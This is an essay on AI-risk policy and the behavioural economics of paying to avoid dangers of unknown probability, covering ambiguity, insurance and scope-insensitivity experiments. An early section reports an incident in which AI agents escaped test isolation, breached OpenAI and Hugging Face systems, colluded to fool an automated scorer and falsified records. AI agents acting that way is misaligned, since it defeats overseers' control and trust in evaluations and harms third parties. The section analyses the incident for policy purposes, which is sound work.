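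Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), makes the rule less absolute. An intervention needs stronger justification the more it relies on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They doubt that a ban on spreading powerful models could meet this standard, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones and there is no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which would help under every scenario but requires many agencies to cooperate.

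### The Hugging Face attack

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that little evidence could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. Some evidence came in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

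Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received impossible tasks. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries made by the agents, all on a small scale.

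In these observed cases, AI systems pursued a goal nobody had given them, cooperated without permission and tried to hide what they had done. Tokson could only illustrate these steps with simpler failures. How far this should raise an estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on how much more likely such an attack was in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If it was four times as likely, a prior estimate of 0.1% becomes 0.4%, 1% becomes 3.9%, and 10% becomes 31%. But the factor of four is also a guess, and people whose estimates began a hundredfold apart would still be nearly eightyfold apart.

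The attack doesn't provide a frequency either. The 700 agents read one another's messages, so they are closer to one case than to 700. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model working with reduced safeguards. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198, out of the test's 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Even with those answers, nobody would know how often an attack like this leads to catastrophe, because no such attack has led to one.

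In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She is describing progress toward a takeover, not a 50% chance of one, since the remaining steps might be much harder. She also expects that within six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This claim is more useful for policy because investigators may be able to test it.

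By Narayanan and Kapoor's own standards, the attack strengthens the case for some rules. If a government required AI companies to isolate agents during tests and report escapes, it would now be responding to a demonstrated harm, and the burden would fall on the companies responsible. It could justify these rules without a probability of extinction. The case for a general halt to AI development would still depend on a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

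The attack also affects how much the six months of tests can be expected to achieve. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI saw signs of the activity later that month, but OpenAI uncovered the attack only after an alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. Directors who assume that tests would halve the danger therefore have to allow for staff overlooking what the tests reveal. They also have to allow for harm from the tests themselves, since OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of how dangerous they were. If tests added more danger than they removed, a higher probability of catastrophe would be a reason against them.

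## Whether people pay more to avoid a danger of unknown probability

A government that adds an ambiguity premium to its safety budget can argue that citizens dislike unknown probabilities and would pay the premium themselves. Experimenters have tested this by comparing how much people pay to avoid the same loss when its probability is known and when it is unknown.

Ellsberg's urn bets can't show whether people pay more to avoid a danger of unknown probability, because his bettors could win money but not lose any. The preference he described is easy to reproduce. In *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019), 158 of 200 people chose the urn with known proportions both when they bet on red and when they bet on black. The questionnaire had no option for people with no preference, so it can't show how strong the preference was.

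### Insurance against unlikely losses

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked professional actuaries and other economically trained people to price insurance as buyers or sellers. When a loss was unlikely, both buyers and sellers set higher prices if its probability was ambiguous. Sellers were more averse to ambiguity than buyers, so some ambiguous dangers may go uninsured because sellers ask for more than buyers will pay.

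A later experiment measured the size of the effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise*, asked 80 people at American insurance companies, most of them actuaries, what they would charge to insure a house for a year against $100,000 of damage from a flood, a hurricane or a fire. They were given estimates from two firms that model such dangers. In one version, both firms put the chance of damage at 1%. In another, the firms agreed only that it was between 0.5% and 2%. In a third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. The experiment was a web survey, so the insurers risked no money.

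Average premiums were 25% higher when the firms gave a range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they contradicted each other. About half of the insurers charged less for the known probability than for either kind of ambiguity.

These averages don't prove that insurers dislike ambiguity. Someone who thinks that 0.5% and 2% are equally likely has a best guess of 1.25%, which is 25% more than 1%. An insurer indifferent to ambiguity could therefore have charged the full extra 25%. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of the two estimates, but an insurer's expected loss depends on the ordinary average. When they repeated the analysis after subtracting the expected loss from each premium, ambiguity still raised the price. However, they subtracted $1,125 for the ambiguous cases when the right figure is $1,250, so they made only half the needed correction.

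The medians are better evidence for aversion. The median one-year premium was between 50% and 92.5% higher under ambiguity, and averaging can't easily explain an increase that large. An insurer who followed maxmin expected utility would have assumed a 2% probability of damage and charged double. I think many insurers add something for ambiguity, but the experiment leaves the amount very uncertain.

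*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large real stakes and very small probabilities of loss. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance, whether or not they knew the probability, while many others paid surprisingly large amounts. When participants didn't know the probability, fewer paid nothing and the rest paid more, as the premium view predicts.

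But when the experimenters made the ambiguous probability 1,000 times higher, payments hardly changed. Suppose someone pays $20 to insure against losing $10,000. If the chance of the loss is 1 in 100,000, the payment is 200 times the expected loss, and if the chance is 1 in 100, the payment is a fifth of the expected loss. So the same payment can look like a huge premium or a large discount, depending on a probability that the buyer has largely ignored. Schade and colleagues found that what people paid depended much more on worry than on subjective probability. In an earlier paper, *Low-probability insurance decisions*, Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002) reported that people's degree of concern explained who paid nothing and who paid far too much, whereas their probability judgements didn't.

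Insurance also differs from protection that makes the loss less likely. In the experiment in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices*, people were more likely to buy insurance as the ambiguous probability of a loss increased. When they could only take precautions, they spent more if they knew the probability than if it was ambiguous.

That is the opposite of paying more because the probability is unknown. The theory of Alary and colleagues allows for it, because full insurance removes the whole financial loss, while a partly effective precaution, like the company's six months of tests, leaves people facing an unknown probability.

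### Fear of unlikely losses and hope about likely ones

Hogarth and Kunreuther also found that buyers' aversion to ambiguity weakened as losses became more likely, and that buyers preferred ambiguity when a loss was very likely. Viscusi and Chesson found a similar reversal in 1999 among business owners and managers who considered storm damage. Sozzo explains their result with the example of a patient whose doctor gives a probability that she has a serious disease, while other doctors give higher or lower figures. If the first doctor's figure is low, she fears that the higher ones are right and would rather have the single estimate. If it is high, the disagreement gives her hope.

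Researchers have combined such results with those for gains into what they call the fourfold pattern of ambiguity attitudes.

| | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | People seek ambiguity | People avoid ambiguity |
| Loss | People avoid ambiguity | People seek ambiguity |

Ellsberg's bettors had a 50% chance of winning, which counts as likely here. In most experiments "unlikely" means a chance of about 10%.

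People could produce this pattern without disliking ignorance. Suppose they treat every unknown probability as closer to 50% than it is, so that around 10% becomes 15% and around 90% becomes 85%. They would then pay more to avoid an unlikely loss, and less to avoid a likely one, than if they knew the probability. With gains, they would prefer the unknown probability when the gain is unlikely and the known one when it is likely. Economists call this ambiguity-insensitivity. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) found it in all 30 countries where they ran the same experiment. If the extra payment comes from an inflated probability, an agency has less reason to treat it as a considered preference. The models behind the premium view usually assume that people dislike ambiguity whatever the probability. Such people would never choose a loss of unknown probability over an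 equally likely loss of known probability.

The pattern also appears outside urns and insurance. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found all four parts of it in two experiments on the movements of stock indices. It also seems to hold when people choose for someone else. *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) reports no systematic difference between people's decisions about their own losses and those about other people's, and both fitted the pattern for losses.

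*Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* reports that only a minority of studies find aversion to ambiguity when losses are at least moderately likely. Others find that people don't care about ambiguity or prefer it, and a few find that people gradually shift towards preferring it as the loss becomes more likely.

One study seems to contradict the pattern but may support it. In *Decision under ambiguity*, Inukai and Takahashi (2009) asked 122 students about imaginary losses of roughly $10, $100 and $1,000. An urn held 90 balls, of which 30 were red and the rest blue or green in unknown proportions. The students first chose between losing the money if a red ball came out, a known chance of one third, and losing it if a blue ball came out. Between 65% and 77% chose the known chance, depending on the sum. Inukai and Takahashi concluded that people avoid ambiguity for losses as well as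 for gains.

The students then chose between losing on blue or green, a known chance of two thirds, and losing on red or green, an unknown chance between one third and 1. This time 55% to 57% chose the unknown chance. Someone who avoids ambiguity when a loss is unlikely and prefers it when the loss is likely would give both sets of answers, though Inukai and Takahashi describe them as inconsistent for the $100 loss.

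Suspicion is another possible explanation. The most common pair of answers, given by 35% to 43% of the students, was to accept a loss on red in the first question and on red or green in the second. Anyone who suspected the experimenters of filling the urn with blue balls would have made the same choices, but would have been acting on a single probability rather than reacting to ambiguity.

The timing of a loss can also be ambiguous. Chesson and Viscusi (2003), in *Commonalities in time and ambiguity aversion for long-term risks*, found that many business owners and managers disliked not knowing when an outcome would happen. Those who disliked this more also tended to be more averse to unknown probabilities of storm damage.

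### Experiments that find little aversion to ambiguous losses

Most of the studies that support the fourfold pattern tested only part of it, and their designs differed. The combined pattern might therefore reflect differences in method as much as people's attitudes to ambiguity. To address this, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, used one method throughout, with more than 500 participants and real money at stake.

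Each participant received €20 and chose a colour before learning what it was for. In the treatments with losses, an assistant later drew a chip from a bag, and the participant lost the €20 if it had the chosen colour. The bag held chips of up to two colours in some treatments and up to ten in others, so a participant with no reason to expect one colour more than another would put the chance of losing at 50% or 10%. Nobody in the room knew the mix, and participants could inspect the bag afterwards. Because participants chose their own colours, the experimenters couldn't have rigged the bag against them.

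Participants first chose between this bag and one with a known 50% or 10% chance of losing. They then compared the unknown bag with nine known chances, ranging from 1% to 25% for the unlikely loss. Someone who is indifferent between the unknown bag and a known 13% chance of losing €20 would accept an extra 3 percentage points of danger to avoid the ambiguity. Five of the nine chances were above 10% and only three were below it, so participants had ample room to show aversion to ambiguity.

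In *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), Kocher and colleagues found clear aversion to ambiguity only for moderately likely gains, as in Ellsberg's problem. In the other treatments that involved only gains or only losses, including the one with a 10% chance of a loss, participants as a group were either neutral toward ambiguity or preferred it.

This result is partly consistent with the fourfold pattern. Most participants were neutral in every treatment, but those who weren't tended to avoid ambiguity when a loss was unlikely and seek it when a loss was moderately likely. The pattern may describe a minority whose preferences don't show in the averages because most people are neutral. The neutral majority matters more to a government that wants to know what the public would pay.

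l'Haridon and colleagues tested a larger and more varied group, 2,939 students. The students chose between a certain gain or loss and a draw from an urn of eight numbered balls, with up to €20 at stake in local purchasing power. One urn held the numbers 1 to 8 exactly once each, while in the other some numbers might be missing and others repeated. The researchers measured aversion by the difference between the certain amounts that a student considered as good as each urn. For gains they found aversion in every country. For losses it was much weaker, and unlike many earlier researchers they found little sign that people seek ambiguity.

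They also found very large differences between individuals, and their best model explained only 3% of that variation. They could explain between 10% and 19% of the remaining variation, in how one person's answers changed from task to task, compared with about 75% for the same kind of choice with known probabilities. Much of what looks like an attitude to ambiguity in these tests may be confusion or carelessness. They also note that Giné and colleagues found no correlation in India between people's measured ambiguity aversion and whether they bought insurance.

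*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) re-examines choices that 154 people made in an experiment published in 2014. Each participant repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, and each asset paid out in only one of three possible states. Participants knew that the second state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the first and third. Anyone who disliked this ambiguity could avoid it by buying equal amounts of the first and third assets, because the payment would then be the same whichever of those two states occurred.

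Dembo and colleagues collected many choices from each person, so they could test whole theories instead of single preferences. They calculated the smallest cut in a person's budgets that would remove every conflict between the choices and a theory. For expected utility with equal probabilities for the three states, which is the best-guess approach, a cut of 10% or less was enough for 28.6% of the participants. The scores were very similar in a matching experiment where people knew all three probabilities, so participants were no worse at following the theory when they had to supply their own.

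Other theories did somewhat better under ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues considered a version of Hurwicz's rule, which weights the best and worst cases, and a theory in which people use equal probabilities but needn't maximise expected utility. Using whichever theory explained each person better raised the share within 10% to 50%. Hurwicz's rule fitted 42.9% of people better, and the other theory 44.8%. The weight that best fitted people's choices was just above one half, the value at which Hurwicz's rule gives the same answer as the best guess in this experiment. So the average aversion was mild, even though the experiment involved only gains, for which researchers find aversion most reliably.

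### When experts contradict one another

Two experts may agree that the probability of a danger lies between 0.5% and 2%, or one may give a precise estimate of 0.5% and the other 2%. The lowest and highest values are the same in both cases, but Cabantous and colleagues expected insurers to dislike the disagreement more, because it implies that at least one expert is wrong, while agreement on a range implies only that the problem is hard. Cabantous's earlier study of French actuaries, published in 2007, had suggested this.

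Across all three hazards, contradiction raised the one-year premium by only 4.5% more than a shared range did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The results for individual hazards conflicted. The table compares premiums under contradiction with those under a shared range, for one-year contracts and for 20-year contracts with a fixed annual price.

| Hazard | One-year contract | 20-year contract |
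|---|---|---|
| Flood | 8.5% higher | 30.4% higher |
| Hurricane | 13.9% higher | 16.3% higher |
| House fire | 8.3% lower | 29.4% lower |

Only the differences for fire were statistically significant, and they were in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. Each insurer saw three of the nine combinations of hazard and advice, so each combination got about 27 answers. With groups that small and six comparisons, the one-year result for fire (p = 0.049) isn't persuasive, although the 20-year result (p = 0.013) is somewhat stronger.

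The fire result is odder given what the insurers thought of the modelling firms. When the firms agreed on a single figure for fire, 58% of insurers thought the firms had done their work very well, but only 20% did when the firms contradicted each other. Yet the insurers charged less when the firms contradicted each other than when the firms gave a range. The insurers may have dismissed the more alarming firm and relied on their own long records of house fire claims. Disagreement about floods and hurricanes hurt the firms' reputation less, perhaps because insurers are used to it.

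When evidence about a risk conflicts, the way people receive it also affects how large they think the risk is. In 1991 Viscusi and his colleagues asked people which known risk they considered equivalent to an ambiguous one described by several studies. People perceived a greater risk when the studies' estimates were further apart, when they read the most worrying study last, or when it was the most recent, so they weren't simply averaging the studies. These effects were modest for the typical person, but some people responded as though they had seen only the most alarming study, and others only the most reassuring one.

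Some of the same researchers have since warned against giving in to such reactions. In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) treat ambiguity aversion as a distortion caused by imprecise estimates. They argue that people tend to overreact when probabilities are uncertain and the possible outcomes are severe, using drinking water and prescription drugs as examples.

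People may dislike conflicting expert estimates slightly more than a range that the experts agree on, but nobody has shown this convincingly. The difference seems to depend on whether people expected the experts to agree.

### When people have nothing to compare

Most of the experiments so far showed people both a known and an unknown probability. The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky suspected in 1995 that this comparison creates much of the aversion. They asked people how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by guessing the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. One bag held 50 red chips and 50 black, and the other held an unknown mixture. People who priced both bags offered about $24 for the known bag and $15 for the unknown one. People who priced only one bag offered about $18 on average for either bag.

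Fox and Tversky called this comparative ignorance. People who see only the unknown bag treat it as an ordinary gamble, but they notice how little they know about it when they also see the known bag. Chow and Sarin later found that the gap shrinks without a comparison but doesn't always disappear, so Fox and Tversky's conclusion is probably too strong. l'Haridon and colleagues also suspect that presenting a known bag alongside an unknown one draws attention to the missing information and makes answers less consistent, and they suggest using more natural sources of uncertainty.

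If comparing known and ambiguous risks side by side exaggerates aversion to ambiguity, the results of Kocher and colleagues are more striking, because their participants compared the two bags directly and still showed little aversion to ambiguous losses. The higher premiums that Cabantous and colleagues found are harder to interpret, because each insurer priced one danger with a known probability and two with ambiguous ones. Insurers who saw only an ambiguous danger might have charged a smaller extra premium for it.

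Outside the laboratory, people seldom face a danger of unknown probability alongside an otherwise identical one whose probability is known. A resident deciding whether to pay for a flood barrier usually sees only one forecast, which may be vague. The comparative ignorance hypothesis suggests that a vague forecast won't make her pay much more unless someone draws her attention to the vagueness.

### Paying into a shared defence

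Many defences work only if enough people pay for them, unlike insurance on one's own house. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in an experiment designed with climate change in mind. They recruited 1,500 people from across Spain, matching the population in age, sex and education.

Participants were in groups of five, and each had €5 in a common safe that a thief might empty. Each member could privately pay into a fund for a better safe, and if the fund reached a threshold, theft became much less likely. Some participants knew that the threshold was equally likely to be €5 or €10, while others knew only that it was one or the other. Some knew the exact probability of theft, while others knew only a limit on it. Brañas-Garza and colleagues give the probabilities in two ways, but in both the known figure lies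 in the middle of the ambiguous range.

Their theory, based on maxmin expected utility, predicted larger contributions under ambiguity. One of their two sets of figures shows why. Suppose the theft has a known probability of 80% without the better safe and 20% with it, and that your payment decides whether the group reaches the threshold. If you pay nothing, you keep €1 on average. If you pay an amount *c*, you keep

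0.8 × (5 − c),

so you should be willing to pay up to €3.75. Now suppose you know only that the probability is at least 60% without the safe and at most 40% with it. Under maxmin you expect to lose everything if you don't pay, and to keep 0.6 × (5 − c) if you do. Any payment below €5 then looks better than none.

An ambiguous threshold should have a more mixed effect. If all five members pay €1 and the threshold is equally likely to be €5 or €10, they have a 50% chance of reaching it. If the probabilities are unknown, a maxmin chooser assumes that the threshold is €10. Paying €1 each then seems wasteful to her, so she would want everyone to pay either €2 or nothing.

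Ambiguity had no average effect on contributions, whether it concerned the theft, the threshold or both. The experiment had enough participants that it would probably have detected any effect large enough to matter in practice. People who did well on a test of careful thinking responded no differently from the rest, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result. The main exception was risk-averse people, who contributed more under ambiguity than when they knew all the probabilities. They still contributed less than others overall, apparently because they expected little from their fellow members.

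Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that policymakers needn't worry much about ambiguity when they ask the public to pay for a common defence. The experiment supports this only for mild, inconspicuous ambiguity. The instructions never pointed out that anything was unknown, and each participant saw only one version of the problem, so comparative ignorance had little chance to affect their choices. The participants also had fairly informative limits on the probability of harm. For example, they knew that a theft would happen at most two times in five.

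## Whether payments follow the numbers when numbers are given

Measuring an ambiguity premium requires knowing what people would pay if they knew the probability. That payment is a useful benchmark only if people pay more when the stated probability is higher. If someone would pay $100 to avoid either a 1 in 10,000 danger or a 1 in 1,000 danger, then we can't tell whether a $100 payment to avoid a danger of unknown probability includes a premium or a discount.

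### Why twice the protection should be worth almost twice as much

Someone who pays *v* to cut her chance of dying this year by *r* gives up some consumption for a better chance of living. At the most she would pay, the loss and the gain are equal:

u(c) − u(c − v) = r × V.

Here u(c) is her satisfaction from consuming *c* this year, and V is the value to her of the rest of her life. If the cut doubles, the right side doubles, so the left side must too. As long as *v* is small compared with *c*, each extra dollar she pays lowers her satisfaction by about as much as the last, so *v* also nearly doubles.

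Suppose a person consumes $55,000 a year and would pay $1,000 to reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000. If the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer at the rate Jones assumes, she should pay about $1,964 to reduce it by 2 in 10,000. The amount is less than $2,000 only because paying the first $1,000 leaves her slightly poorer.

### How far the answers fall short

Harvard risk researchers James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about health risks in 1999 and found that most were poorly designed to test whether willingness to pay (WTP) follows the size of the cut in risk. They also repeated a recent survey whose results had looked plausible, and found that its answers were seriously insensitive to probability. In their own telephone surveys, they asked some people to value two cuts of different sizes, and also compared separate groups that each valued a different cut. WTP typically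 rose by less than economic theory predicts. Economists call this scope insensitivity, which means that WTP barely changes when the benefit changes greatly.

Later surveys measured the shortfall. *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity* (Krupnick 2001) reports what Canadians would pay to reduce their chance of dying over the next ten years by 1 in 1,000 and by 5 in 1,000. They were willing to pay only about 1.6 times as much for the larger cut, which gave five times the protection. The implied VSL was therefore about C$3.8 million for the small cut and C$1.2 million for the large one, whereas proportional answers would have implied the same VSL for both. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues 2001) found similar values in the United States and Canada, from $930,000 to $4.8 million. In those surveys, too, WTP rose with the size of the cut.

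These people took the numbers into account, but an agency that based its value of a statistical life (VSL) on their answers could triple it by asking about a smaller cut in risk. This matters for AI safety measures that remove a tiny share of the risk, because survey answers about tiny cuts tend to imply very high values per life.

American agencies have relied mainly on evidence from wages. The workshop proceedings that Hsu (1999) edited, *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues*, describe how the Environmental Protection Agency settled on a VSL of $5.8 million in 1997 dollars. The agency used 26 studies, most of them about the risk of fatal accidents at work, with individual estimates from $700,000 to $16.3 million. Workers who accept higher pay for a dangerous job are making a real choice, so this evidence avoids the objection that survey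 answers are hypothetical. But economists who infer a VSL from wages have to assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are, and workers may be no better than survey respondents at telling a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 2 in 10,000.

### Ladders, dots and comparisons

People may give small probabilities too little attention because they can't picture them. Hammitt and Graham tried to help some respondents by comparing probabilities to time, for instance by saying that a chance of 20 in 100,000 is like 105 minutes in a year. In comparisons between separate groups, the analogy made no difference to how strongly willingness to pay responded to the size of the risk reduction.

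Payments have followed the size of a risk reduction more closely when people were shown it in a picture. In 1993 John Loomis and Pierre duVair showed people cuts of 25%, 50% or 75% in a risk, using either a pie chart or a risk ladder, on which higher rungs stand for higher risks. With both pictures, people who saw a larger cut were willing to pay more.

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, compared three pictures with no picture. They asked Americans about a side-impact airbag that would lower a driver's yearly chance of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Some people learned that the chance without the airbag was 2.5 in 10,000, and others that it was 2 in 10,000, so the first group should have been willing to pay about twice as much as the second. Interviewers named a price for the airbag, then a higher or lower one depending on the answer.

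Before the interview, one group received a ladder with a linear scale, and another received a ladder with a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples of risk. Both ladders marked familiar dangers, such as dying in a fire (1.5 in 100,000 a year). A third group received a sheet with 25,000 dots, and a fourth received nothing.

Willingness to pay (WTP) rose with the size of the risk reduction in all three groups shown a picture, but not in the group without one. *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* also reports that answers were consistent with proportionality among people shown the logarithmic ladder or the dots. This is the best evidence that people can respond sensibly to small probabilities, but it comes from a single pair of risk reductions. The larger reduction removed 40% of the danger and the smaller one 25%, so someone who thought only in percentages would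 have paid 1.6 times as much for the larger one. In a survey, that is hard to distinguish from paying twice as much, which is what proportionality requires.

The logarithmic ladder may also have worked partly by luck. The larger cut covers about 1.8 times the distance of the smaller one on that ladder, so people who paid by distance alone would have looked nearly proportional in their response to risk. With other cuts, their payments would be far from proportional. A drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 covers the same distance on the ladder as a drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, but it removes ten times as much risk.

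In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) asked what ordinary people need to know before a tiny probability affects their judgement. They told people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant, compared it with other risks such as death in a car accident, and tested whether people could tell which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, especially comparison scenarios with their own stated probabilities.

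A resident might learn, for instance, that the plant is more dangerous than a year of driving on quiet, flat roads but less dangerous than a year of driving on icy mountain roads, with a probability for each. She has feelings about both kinds of driving and can place the plant between them. Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with evaluability, a concept that the psychologist Christopher Hsee and others had recently introduced. People give little weight to a quantity, however important, if they have no sense of what counts as high or low.

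Comparisons can also push people towards a particular answer. In the survey that titotal cites, graduates gave far lower estimates of the chance of extinction from AI once the researchers had mentioned lightning and changed the answer format. So a surveyor who chooses familiar dangers to make a probability meaningful also influences how large it seems.

### Paying nothing or far too much

People given the same probability can pay very different amounts, which an average doesn't show. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey ran laboratory auctions in which people bid for insurance against losing real money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. When losses were more likely, bids were closer to the expected loss. Schade and colleagues later found the same split with larger stakes, as an earlier section described.

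People who bid nothing may treat any rare enough event as though it couldn't happen, while people who do worry about it may find a 1% chance as frightening as a 5% one. The average payment across both groups can then be proportional to the risk even if no buyer's own payment is. Suppose half of a group would pay $20 to insure against a danger and the rest nothing, so that the average is $10. If the risk halves and half of the buyers stop worrying about it, the average also halves, to $5, but everyone who still buys insurance pays $20. A government that set a safety budget from such an average would spend too much in one group's view and too little in the other's.

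Strong feelings about an outcome can make its probability matter even less. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of getting a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Chance | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the danger became 99 times as likely, the payment to avoid losing $20 rose eighteenfold, but the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Fear may not explain all of this difference. It is easy to work out 99% of $20, but a shock has no price, so people have to guess what avoiding it is worth as well as adjust for the probability.

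Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* uses the term "probability neglect" for cases where the emotional impact of an outcome draws people's attention away from its likelihood. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, allows for people giving small probabilities too much weight, but it does not imply that this weight changes dramatically with how frightening a danger is. The paper's examples of the resulting harm include travellers who drive, which is more dangerous, because they are afraid to fly, and children who miss Halloween because their parents fear razor blades in the sweets.

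In a related essay, Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people who neglect probability give up too much to avoid very unlikely dangers. Their argument is convincing for razor blades, but it depends on the danger being unlikely. If avoiding a 1% chance of a shock is worth $7 to people, then they are paying too little when they offer only $10 to avoid a nearly certain one. Probability neglect therefore can't show that the public would overpay for AI safety unless we already know that catastrophe is unlikely.

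### When everyone shares the loss

Catastrophes differ from crashes and shocks because they strike many people at once. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2026) tested whether this alone changes what people will pay for protection. The experimenters gave 91 people, mainly students in Rome, €20 each and a 5% chance of losing it. In one condition, each participant faced a separate random draw. In the other, a single draw decided whether everyone in the session lost their money. Participants stated the most they would pay to avoid the risk in each condition, and the experimenters then drew a price between €0 and €20. If a participant's stated maximum was above the price, they paid the price and were safe, so nobody could gain by misstating their maximum.

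People facing an expected loss of €1 were willing to pay an average of €2.21 for protection when they bore the danger alone and €1.92, or 13% less, when they shared it. They couldn't have been hoping others would pay for them, because in both conditions a payment protected only the person who made it. Manghi and Di Cagno conclude that a loss seems less severe when everyone suffers it, and call this the shared burden effect.

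They suggest that sharing makes people less averse to losses. Their data provide little support for this, since participants' measured loss aversion didn't predict how far their payments fell. They also asked how much of an imaginary €100,000 people would pay to eliminate a danger. The average was about €54,500 for fatal illness, which strikes individuals, and €41,700 for nuclear war. People may have offered more for illness simply because they think it is more likely to kill them.

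The laboratory result is reasonably clear for a loss of €20, though the sample was small. If it also holds for extinction, in which everybody shares the loss, people would pay somewhat less to avoid extinction than to avoid an equally likely private death. But a 13% discount is small compared with the error from scope insensitivity. In Krupnick's survey, people would pay about two thirds less for the larger cut in risk than their payment for the smaller one implied.

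### Dividing money among threats to survival

A government that has decided what to spend on preventing extinction still has to divide the money among AI, pandemics and other threats. Probabilities matter here in a way that most people find unfamiliar, because humanity survives only if it survives every threat. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example with two independent catastrophes. Humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The second project looks far better, since it adds 40 percentage points rather than 5. But the chance of surviving both catastrophes is

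9% × 40% = 3.6% with the first project, and

4% × 80% = 3.2% with the second.

The first project is better because it multiplies a survival chance by 2.25, while the second only doubles one. In general, the next dollar should go to the threat where it raises the chance of survival by the largest proportion. A threat should therefore get more money if spending reduces it easily or if humanity is less likely to survive it.

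Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such threats. Each problem gave the probability of each disaster and how much the whole budget would reduce that probability. Participants responded well to differences in how much good the money would do. They responded much less to differences in the chance of survival. In a formula fitted to their allocations, this factor had only about a quarter of the weight it had in a similar formula fitted to the best allocations.

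Participants also spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness where an equal three-way split scores about 1.10, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and participants' allocations averaged 1.03. The 1.03 seems to have been calculated from the average answer to each problem, which may exaggerate the evenness. If half of the participants had put everything on one threat and half on another, the average would be an even split between the two, even though nobody chose that.

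Elga and colleagues then tried two ways to help participants. They told one group how likely humanity was to avoid each disaster, instead of how likely each disaster was. They told another group the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which nearly gives away the answer. Neither group did better, and 59% of the second group failed an attention check, compared with about 35% in the original experiment. Elga and colleagues suggest offering decision-makers a choice between complete budgets, each labelled with the overall risk that would remain.

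The example assumes terrible odds of survival, and the mistake is much smaller when survival is likely. If humanity has a 95% chance of surviving AI, cutting that danger by one percentage point is worth only about 5% more than a one-point cut in a danger humanity is almost sure to survive. If the chance of surviving AI is 50%, it is worth twice as much as that other cut. Multiplying the chances of survival therefore matters mainly to people who think catastrophe is likely. People who put the danger at a few per cent can compare projects by the percentage points of risk they remove and make only a small error.

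People do better when they can make a simple choice about extinction many times. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 157 people chose 100 times between a safe gamble and a risky one, for real money. The safe gamble paid 1p half the time. The risky one paid 10p 47.5% of the time, but had a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. Some players kept their earlier winnings after extinction, while others lost everything.

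For players who kept their winnings, each risky choice brought 4.25p more on average than a safe one, but put all their future winnings at a 5% risk. It was therefore worth taking only when those future winnings were worth less than

4.25p ÷ 0.05 = 85p,

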